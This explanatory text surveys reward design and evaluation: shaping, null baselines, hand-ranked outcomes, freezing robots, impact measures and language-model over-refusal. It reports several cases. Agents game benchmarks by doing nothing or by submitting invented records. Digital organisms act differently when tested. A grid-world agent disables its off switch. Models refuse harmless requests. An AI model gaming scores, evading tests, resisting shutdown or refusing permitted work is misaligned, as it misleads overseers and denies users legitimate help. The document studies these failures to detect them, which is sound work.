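The penalty for lingering is 0.5 points per step, so staying put scores much worse than crashing immediately. A successful run scores higher than either, because it earns 10 points at the end plus a reward for getting closer. The trained robot succeeded in 81 per cent of test runs in which the simulator allowed no collisions. Early in training, though, crashing would have been a better choice than waiting.

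Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues also penalized time when they gave their robot a destination. The robot lost up to 0.8 points per step, depending on its speed and direction, but lost nothing while it drove straight at the goal at full speed. It gained 10 points for arriving and lost 10 for a collision, so it lost more from thirteen steps in the worst direction than from a crash.

This version reached the goal in 96.9 per cent of test runs, compared with 67.9 per cent for a version that earned points for moving towards the goal and had no constant penalty. It also took fewer steps, averaging 79 compared with 173. But Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues switched off collision detection for these tests so the robot could continue after hitting something. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the robot reach the goal more directly, but it can't show whether the robot crashed more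 often.

A designer can remove the incentive to crash by also deducting the time penalty for the rest of the run when a robot crashes. Suppose a robot loses 0.05 points for each second it is in the corridor, up to 60 seconds, so standing still loses 3 points. If a collision loses only 1 point and ends the run, crashing immediately scores better than standing still. If the robot also loses points for the remaining seconds, an immediate crash loses 4 points and scores worse than standing still.

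If penalties are badly matched, a near miss can lose more points than a crash. In Ibork and colleagues' safety term, a collision loses 1 point before rescaling, while merging 6 metres from the next car loses 2. Their cars still merged more safely than cars using the comparison method, so this mismatch may have had little effect in practice.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do it without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as

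F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, or 1 if later rewards count in full. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. With γ = 1, any loop adds up to zero, so circling earns nothing.

Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, every policy that starts from the same state gets the same total from shaping, so shaping can't change how the policies rank.

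One objective for the corridor awards 1 point at the exit and subtracts 1 for each collision. If the potential is −0.05 for each metre left to walk, it is −1 at the entrance and 0 at the exit.

| Metres walked | Original score | Shaping while walking | Settlement at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 19 | −0.19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
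| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.80 |

Shaping raises every total by exactly 1 point. The score still dips between standing still and arriving, so shaping doesn't help a random search that uses only the total for each run. It does help methods that learn from individual steps, because they get a reward as soon as the robot steps forward rather than only when it reaches the exit.

If the designer left out the settlement at the end, a robot that stood still would get nothing from shaping, while one that arrived would get 1 point. That might improve the objective, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

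Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary if the designer wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment works. Any other added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make a worse policy score best in some environments. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't have this form. They also showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

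The guarantee applies to bad optima as well as good ones. If the corridor score counts only collisions, standing still is the best policy both before and after shaping. To change that, the designer needs a reward that doesn't cancel out, such as the stalling penalty of Rudin and colleagues. Under this penalty, a robot that waits far from its target loses points it can't regain by running there later.

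## How can designers find out what an objective really rewards?

Designers can find many flaws in an objective before any search starts by scoring a few simple policies on it, which usually takes far less time than training an agent. Other flaws show up only in the winning runs, so one check must come after the search.

### Score the agent that does nothing

An objective's *null baseline* is the score an inactive policy gets. If this baseline is better than the score of a competent hand-written policy, the objective rewards inaction, and a better search won't help.

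The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents, which are language models that look up bookings or orders and change them at a user's request. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on it that did nothing. This agent passed 6 per cent of the retail tasks and 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

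The inactive agent did so well because τ-bench mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. In some tasks the user asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and it passes too because these tasks don't require any particular text in the reply.

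Testing for reliability doesn't expose the problem. τ-bench can also measure how often an agent passes the same task in all of *k* attempts. This rate falls as *k* grows if an agent makes occasional mistakes, but it stays at 38 per cent for the inactive agent because that agent does the same thing every time.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4 per cent. Again, it passed because the correct outcome needed no change to the database and no output. Their count is slightly lower than Zhu and colleagues' 6 per cent, which would be about seven tasks, but both results show that the problem is much smaller in retail. The probe ran τ-bench's own scoring code and did not need to call a language model.

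*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this check into a rule. A score *f* is acceptable as a headline result only if

*f*(inactive agent) + ε ≤ *f*(reference agent)

where ε is a margin greater than zero. If a score fails, nobody should use it to train or tune an agent. The rule caught problems in a project that moved database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, two database systems. An empty translation had beaten the real agent on every headline score published up to then. One of those scores compared the output of the original code with the output of the translation, and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. The original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 test cases, so an empty translation would get full marks on all 11.

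Doing nothing is one of several policies that take no skill. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that output all the data it could find, which passed 40 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of its retail tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. F1 combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, the program's F1 score is 2π/(1 + π), and in R-Judge π is 0.527. The program's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, no better than guessing.

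It therefore makes sense to score inaction, every other constant action, and a random policy. The designer also has to work out what counts as inaction in her simulator. The simulated Humanoid that earned about 5,000 points for standing still had to keep its balance. If she tested it by sending zero to every motor, it would fall over and score much less, and she wouldn't discover that standing still scores well.

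An objective can be flawed even when its null baseline, the score for doing nothing, is low. In the CARLA contest, a parked car scored zero, yet cars could get their best scores by stopping after about a tenth of the route. A low null baseline also doesn't guarantee that a search won't settle on inaction. In the mountain car task, every successful run beats standing still, but learners still get stuck at the bottom of the valley.

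### Rank a few outcomes by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing an objective on three imagined trips. The car reaches its destination in the first, drives well until it crashes halfway in the second, and stays parked in the third. Almost anyone would rank success above staying parked, and staying parked above a trip sure to end in a crash, so the objective should rank them the same way.

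Knox and colleagues applied this test to nine published reward functions for learned driving. Seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked, though one of those was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The reward in the original CARLA paper gives the car 1 point per metre and deducts almost nothing for a collision. They estimate that a car that crashes halfway through a 1-kilometre trip gets 501 points, while a parked car gets 0.

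If the ranking is right, the designer can work out how much risk the objective tolerates. She looks for the *indifference point*, the success rate *p* at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected score:

score(parked) = *p* × score(success) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash)

One of the two reward functions that passed the ranking test was for a car turning at a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2-second step, gains 1 for completing the turn and loses 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres, and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds.

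| Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the turn | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Never moves | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Driving and staying put score the same when 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1, which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The car then completes about five turns for every crash and, counting the half-turn before the crash, drives roughly 110 metres per collision. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by staying put.

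Knox and colleagues estimate that none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, which is far too lenient for a real road. But raising the collision penalty to a realistic level would make an untrained car more likely to learn not to drive.

Knox and colleagues don't think this justifies a lenient objective. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training. Either way, the designer keeps the true objective fixed and changes only how the car learns.

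Their calculation leaves out discounting, which most learning algorithms use. If each step at the junction counted 1 per cent less than the one before, the indifference point would rise from 0.835 to about 0.87. That change is small, but discounting was enough to make standing still score better than walking for the simulated pedestrian with 8 metres to walk. Repeating the calculation with the learner's discount rate is safer.

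This test covers only the outcomes the designer thinks of. CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 gives 100 points for a perfect trip, 30 for hitting another vehicle halfway and stopping there, and 0 for staying parked. From these scores, the designer can see that crashing halfway ranks above staying parked, but not that stopping early has an advantage. To see that, the designer would also have to score a trip that ends partway without a crash and compare it with a full trip at the car's actual infraction rate.

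### Put zero at the null baseline

A score is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know what an inactive agent would get. In Humanoid, standing still earns about 5,000 points and the best policies earn about 11,500. If those scores were rescaled to 0 and 100, the two thresholds that earlier researchers used, 2,500 and 5,280 points, would become −38 and 4, making it clear that neither is evidence of walking.

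The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contest, part of a series that the French grid operator RTE helps to run, builds this reference point into its rules. Participants write programs that control a simulated electricity grid by switching lines, rerouting power, using batteries and changing how much the generators produce. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for the 2022 edition, in which scores range from −100 to 100 and an agent that does nothing at every step gets exactly 0.

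The score combines the costs of energy lost in the lines, the agent's actions and a blackout. An agent that did nothing would win if only the cost of actions counted. But a blackout costs so much more than the other two that an agent that keeps the grid running to the end of a scenario always beats one that doesn't.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes more of the scoring scale. An agent that completes every scenario gets 80, and to reach 100 it must also minimise energy losses and operating costs. In tests on the 2022 grid, the inactive agent typically lasted 229 five-minute steps, or about 19 hours, before a blackout. The best agent typically lasted 1,263 steps, or more than four days, and averaged 41.8 points, well short of the 80 awarded for completing every scenario.

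An agent can get a positive score without having learned much. The same tests included a greedy agent, which simulates the available actions one step ahead and picks the best. It averaged 37.9 points, so simple look-ahead accounts for most of the improvement over doing nothing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the inactive agent as a basic check that a program has learned the intended behaviour, and treats performance close to the greedy agent's as a sign of a good agent.

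Moving the zero point doesn't affect the search, because it doesn't change how policies rank. It only helps people read the results. An inactive agent also scores about zero in SafeLife, so people could see from its sweep that some agents did worse than one that never acts.

### Report harm and progress separately

A single score can hide a trade between safety and progress. Chalupka, Dickinson and Perona (2015), in *Generalized Regressive Motion*, avoided this in a study of how flies might avoid bumping into each other. They simulated ten fly-like agents walking in a small arena. Each agent stopped when it saw movement that suggested a collision. The study measured two things for each version of the stopping rule:

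- *safety*, the share of potential collisions that the agents prevented by stopping
- *mobility*, the share of stops that were necessary

An agent that stopped at the slightest signal would be perfectly safe but unable to move. The study therefore plotted safety against mobility for 100 settings of its proposed cue, movement towards the nose side of either eye. One setting gave 95 per cent safety with 50 per cent mobility. Agents that relied on *looming*, the way an approaching object grows in view, could also reach 95 per cent safety, but 75 per cent of their stops were unnecessary. Judged on safety alone, the two cues would have looked equally good.

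Mobility in this sense is a weak measure of progress, because it counts stops instead of measuring distance. An agent that never set off would make no stops, so its mobility would be zero divided by zero. An agent that stopped once for a good reason and never moved again would have 100 per cent mobility. This flaw hardly matters for simulated flies that walk by default, but a search that maximised both measures could exploit it.

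Counting agents that get stuck is more direct. IDSIA Robotics' *Deadlocks and Collisions*, a tutorial for a robot navigation simulator, simulates 20 small robots that travel back and forth across each other's paths while trying to keep a safety margin between them. They collide when the margin is small, but a large margin makes them block each other and stop. One experiment varied only this margin, and another also varied a setting called the barrier angle. Lowering that angle reduces deadlocks but can cause collisions.

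| | Margin varied | Margin and angle varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 250 | 5,000 |
| Runs without a collision | 78.8% | 59.8% |
| Runs without a deadlock | 76.4% | 94.5% |
| Runs with neither | 55.6% | 54.3% |
| Average collisions per run | 4.4 | 23.2 |
| Average deadlocked robots per run | 2.6 | 0.6 |

In the first experiment, 197 runs had no collisions, but 58 of those had at least one deadlocked robot. All 197 would have received a perfect score on a collision count. A combined success rate would also have been misleading, since it was almost the same in both experiments even though the robots in the second got stuck much less and collided about five times as often.

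Robots can also make poor progress without getting stuck. The tutorial therefore records *efficacy*, which is 1 for a robot making ideal progress towards its target and 0 for one that is stuck. Efficacy falls gradually as larger margins slow the robots down, a slowdown that a count of deadlocks would miss.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report each collision and how far their cars drive per *disengagement*, which is when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver can lower the distance per disengagement while preventing collisions, so the two figures are more informative together.

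Even when collisions and arrivals are reported separately, the designer still has to decide how many collisions an arrival is worth. Averages over a group also don't show whether the same robots get stuck every time.

### Watch the winning runs and score them again

Once a search has finished, designers should watch what the winner does. For a language model, this means reading the record of its actions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter but opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The agent received a perfect score, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked the submission as invalid. The study recommends scoring only submissions that pass the validity check.

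When a run looks odd, Knox and colleagues suggest editing it as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the objective probably rewards the behaviour, as average speed rewarded the car parked on the ramp. If the edited version scores higher, the search probably got stuck.

It helps to score the winner on a measure that the search never used, because watching won't catch a result that looks right but isn't. Zhang and colleagues did this with ComtradeBench, their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable online service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The benchmark's scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's report on its own work, but didn't compare the records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the program three prepared submissions and also measured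 how well each matched the true records, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Submission | Benchmark's score | Match with true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records, with a tidy report | 0.648 | 0 |

A new measure is only useful if the result depends on what the agent does. Fixing the scoring wasn't enough to tell the models apart, because the software around each model was already retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the results. With that software in place, seven models submitted identical data that matched the true records perfectly. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two leading models. When the models had to handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves, their match with the true records ranged from 0 to 1.

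The second measure also stops being independent if the designer keeps adjusting the objective until that measure looks good. Researchers from eight driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight rewards had been adjusted by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Such a reward may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning, and longer training could reveal a flaw that had not appeared before. A measure that isn't used until tuning is finished gives a fairer test.

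A test can fail if agents behave differently in it than they do elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues recount an early case from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to block mutations that made the organisms replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The population's replication rate rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test didn't detect the faster replicators.

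Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. A mutant that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Testing each mutant repeatedly would have caught more of these mutants.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) mathematically analyses the related question of whether an agent that reliably shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. The danger is a policy that "plays dead" by resting in a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

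A guarantee can be proved if policies that play dead are ruled out. Suppose every policy whose score is within ε of the best shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy whose score is within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average. To rely on this guarantee, designers have to know that the policy isn't playing dead, which they can't establish by watching it stay still in a test.

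### Checking the corridor score

For the ten robots in the corridor, the designer could proceed as follows.

1. She scores ten robots that never move and ten that walk straight to the exit. Her first draft, which counts only collisions, favours the robots that never move, so she drops it. Her second draft gives 1 point for each arrival and subtracts 1 for each collision. The motionless robots score 0 and the walkers score 8.

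2. She works out the indifference point. Under the second draft, ten arrivals with ten collisions would score the same as standing still, which is too lenient for her. She decides that she would rather leave the robots at the entrance than accept more than three collisions, so she raises the penalty to 3.33 points. The walkers now score 3.3. An untrained robot, with 0.06 collisions per metre, would average −3 on a full walk, so she starts the search from the hand-written walking policy.

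3. She multiplies the score by 10. Standing still remains at 0, the walkers get 33, and ten arrivals without a collision would get 100.

4. She records arrivals and collisions for every plan. Suppose the search finds a plan that scores 37 by sending the robots out at ten-second intervals. It averages only 0.4 collisions, but just five robots get out within 60 seconds. The separate figures show her why it beat the walkers. She wants everyone out, so she makes ten arrivals a requirement and searches again.

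5. She watches several runs of the new winner, then tests it on fresh runs and counts how many different robots are outside when time runs out. If the simulator had been adding an arrival whenever something crossed the exit line, one robot stepping back and forth over it could have counted as all ten.

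## When is staying still, or refusing, the right answer?

A self-driving car that loses its front sensors should pull over and stop, even though its passengers don't arrive. The engineering body SAE International calls this a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Similarly, a robot should refuse to put a fork in a toaster, and a customer-service agent should refuse to refund a non-refundable ticket.

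Correct inaction looks the same from the outside as inaction that games the score. A car may stand still because its sensor is broken or because its score counts only collisions. In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed the tasks where the right answer was to refuse.

### A test with two scenes

One way to tell them apart is to remove only the hazard and run the same policy again. If the agent was responding to the hazard, it should now act.

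The car drives on once its sensors are repaired. If the ticket becomes refundable, a good agent issues the refund, while an agent that does nothing fails the task. A robot that learned to stand at the corridor entrance still stands there when nothing in the corridor can cause a collision. The designer shouldn't retrain the robot between the two scenes, because every policy would have zero collisions in the scene without risk, and the search could return any of them.

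Passing this test doesn't prove that stopping was right. A robot that halts for a paper bag will pass, because it will set off when someone takes the bag away. The car that parks on the motorway ramp to raise the average speed might also pass, because merging can score better than parking on a quiet road, so the car might merge once the traffic thinned out.

The designer must also ask whether the agent had a better option during the hazard. The car on the ramp did, since human drivers merge in the same traffic. Stopping was probably the best option for the car without sensors, as long as it stopped somewhere safe and not in the fast lane. Its stopping also wouldn't count as reward hacking under the correlation-based definition, because ordinary driving with the same fault would do worse.

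### Forks, toasters and safe variants

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot arm on hazardous scenes and on safe variants of some of them. A vision-language model first decides whether to reject a task. If it accepts, it names any objects the arm must keep apart, and a separate program steers the arm accordingly.

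| Type of scene | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Must reject | Put a metal cup in the microwave | Refuse |
| Preventable hazard | Move a cup of coffee next to a laptop | Carry it around the laptop, not over it |
| Safe variant | Move a cube next to a laptop | Do the task |

The study compared five versions of the system. In two of them, the model could call functions (tools) to reject the task or to name a specific hazard to avoid.

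| What the model received | Correct rejections | Preventable hazards wrongly rejected | Safe variants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 96 of 96 | 63 of 93 | 42 of 90 |
| Task and written description of the scene | 96 of 96 | 83 of 93 | 58 of 90 |
| Task and image | 96 of 96 | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Task, written description and tools | 96 of 96 | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Task, image and tools | 96 of 96 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

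On the must-reject tasks alone, all five versions score perfectly, as does a program that rejects everything. The safe variants show that one version also rejected nearly two-thirds of harmless tasks. The tools probably helped because they gave the model a way to report a hazard without refusing the whole task.

Much of the problem came from the choice of model. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, partly to save money. In a preliminary comparison without the tools, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 79.8 per cent of tasks, while GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini ER 2 wrongly rejected none.

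The study's two-scene test includes safe variants only for the preventable hazards, where the robot should do the task in both scenes. The tasks that the robot must reject, such as putting a metal cup in the microwave, have no safe counterparts, such as putting a ceramic cup in instead. A model that refused every task involving a microwave could therefore get the metal cup right, and the test wouldn't detect that it also refuses safe tasks.

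Accepting a task also doesn't guarantee completing it safely. With the image and the tools, the arm moved the coffee without entering the hazardous region in 60 per cent of simulated runs, and it moved the cube successfully every time.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop because it misjudges a real hazard. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots that have to cross a crowd. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planning program rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops, which they called the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a workable path usually exists.

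Such a planner predicts where each person will walk and then searches for a route that avoids them all. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. If the estimate of a walker's velocity can be off by 0.3 metres per second, the predicted position can be off by 1.5 metres after five seconds. The possible positions of a few walkers can then cover a whole corridor.

Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person more accurately, but Trautman showed that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. Suppose the planner knows everyone's future path exactly and treats those paths as fixed. Each extra person takes up floor space, so the best remaining route can only get worse. If four friends walk side by side with half-metre gaps between them, a robot 60 centimetres wide can't get through. The friends would probably move apart to let it pass, but the planner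 assumes that nobody reacts to the robot.

Trautman's alternative is to predict the people and the robot jointly. The method starts with a separate prediction for each of them. It then takes every combination of paths and multiplies its probability by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when both would be in the same spot and close to 1 when they are far apart. The most likely combinations are therefore those in which everyone leaves room for everyone else. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination, observes what people do, and calculates again. If someone doesn't make way, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they would, and the robot goes around them.

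Trautman also considered assuming that people would yield to whatever path the robot chose. He rejected this because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

The frozen robot's objective already rewards reaching the destination, so the robot isn't gaming its score by staying still. Better predictions of how people react can get it moving without any change to that objective. In the corridor, where the score counts only collisions, better predictions wouldn't get the agent moving.

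The frozen robot passes the two-scene test because it would drive across an empty room. Its mistake is overlooking a better option when the room is full.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In each of 488 runs, a robot had to cross 6 metres among people getting their food. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. The study counted those runs as unsafe.

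| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Joint prediction | 89 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, allowing several destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

People steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every crowd density, which is good evidence that there was usually a way through. The planner that predicted each person's movement separately often crept along the walls instead of stopping, and many of its runs failed that way.

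The table overstates the benefit of joint prediction because the first planner faced denser crowds. Based on the study's results by density, the third planner's unsafe share would have been about 32 per cent instead of 19 if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the first. That is still half the first planner's rate, although the estimate relies on few runs in the densest crowds.

Trautman and colleagues also tested a simple planner that drove straight towards the goal and slowed down or stopped for people. By design, it was never unsafe. But it stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre, so it would have had the best collision score while failing to cross the densest crowds.

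Joint prediction methods have their own weakness, as they often assume that people will cooperate (*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, 2024), and people don't always do so (*SICNav*, 2023). A robot that relies on people to make way may also inconvenience them. The planner in *TRACER* (Hu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes in a plan's cost the extra movement it would force on people, alongside progress and risk. It also rejects any plan that is too likely to bring a robot too close to someone.

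Methods without joint prediction can also reduce freezing. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to follow groups of people heading the same way. Its motion controller assumes that each person will keep walking at their current velocity. The study measures freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero. This measure would count a sensible pause to let someone pass, but it would miss a robot that creeps forward too cautiously, which *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes as a related failure in thinner crowds.

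### Penalties for changing the world

A designer can't list everything an agent shouldn't break. An *impact measure* instead penalises the agent for how much it changes the world compared with a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize the agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The penalty is the average reduction, across all possible states, in how easily the agent can reach each one now compared with from the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more states.

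Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward of that kind the agent could expect after taking action a in state s. The agent then learns from

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

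where R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

If the agent does nothing, a is ∅ and every difference in the sum is zero. The penalty is therefore zero in every state, however large λ is, and no action can have a lower penalty. As with the collision count, inaction gets the best possible safety score by construction, so the task reward has to give the agent a reason to act.

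That reward isn't always enough. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal usually earns 1 point and ends the run. The agent can't collect any reward after that, so every Qᵢ falls to zero, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing. That is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but if λ is above 1, finishing loses points and the agent never does it. Such an agent fails the two-scene test because it would avoid the goal even in a room with nothing to break.

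Turner and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. The early versions then do too little, which is safer than doing too much. This works only if some λ gives useful behaviour without serious side effects. In SafeLife's pattern-removal task, none of the settings tested for its side-effect penalty achieved this.

In one of their tests, the best outcome is also for the agent to do nothing. The agent is about to be switched off and can reach its goal only by disabling the off switch. With λ at 0.67, the agent using their full method left the switch alone, because avoiding shutdown would have greatly changed how much of the other rewards it could collect. An agent penalised only for reducing that amount disabled the switch, since staying on increased it. In the other four tests, the agent using the full method completed the task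 without the side effect.

Krakovna and colleagues reply by distinguishing a penalty from a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. A penalty would let the robot break the eggs if the reward for the omelette were large enough, but would still deter it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds.

They also show that the choice of baseline matters:

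- If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating it is irreversible.
- If the baseline is a run in which the agent never acts, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt puts it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken in that run.
- If the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, it avoids both problems.

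But doing nothing can be dangerous. A car that stops steering on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the baseline is doing nothing, it includes this crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task. The car with the broken sensor also has to steer and brake to stop safely, so pulling over isn't the same as doing nothing.

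Researchers still use the method. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that it scales to complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it with a designated baseline action, which can be something safer than doing nothing.

### Language models that refuse

Refusing is a language model's equivalent of standing still. A model that refuses every request avoids giving anyone instructions for a weapon, but it also fails to help anyone.

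*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder version of this. Anthropic had trained an earlier assistant on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful and less harmful. It often avoided controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For the new assistant, the researchers asked raters to choose between equally harmless answers by preferring the one that engaged with the request and explained any objection.

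Researchers now measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also contains unsafe requests with similar wording, so it works much like the two-scene test.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals on 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, a larger test. A second language model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Searching for stock phrases would be less reliable, because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer models vary their wording and give reasons, whereas 72 per cent of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical.

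A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how unhelpful a refusal is. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, on which a direct answer scores 1 and a partial answer or a refusal with a useful alternative scores 2. A response that refuses even safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation scores 5.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The models scored so close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests that there was little room to tell them apart.

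Over-refusal is still common in models that take spoken questions. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports average rates of 66.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5, 48.8 per cent for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4 per cent for MiMo-V2-Omni. Every model over-refused less when it also received a written description of the background. *AOR-Bench* also checks whether the models refuse harmful requests, which matters because a model could get a perfect over-refusal score by answering everything.

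### Rewarding a better refusal

Developers have also changed training rewards to reduce over-refusal. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages a reward for a helpful answer with a reward for not refusing.

In August 2025, OpenAI described *safe completions*, a training method it used for GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to comply or refuse depending on how harmful the request looked. The new method scores the answer instead, by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score.

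Suppose someone asks for the exact electrical details of a firework igniter, which could be used in a display or a bomb. The possible answers might compare as follows, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General safety advice and where to find licensed help | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

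As with the Khepera robot's score, doing perfectly on one factor can't make up for failing on the other. The model can still earn a good helpfulness score when it has to refuse, if it explains why and offers a safe alternative. OpenAI reported that the method made models more helpful, and also safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution states that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified, and that the risks of over-caution are as real as the risks of causing harm. Its examples of over-caution include citing unlikely harms and assuming bad intentions on little evidence.

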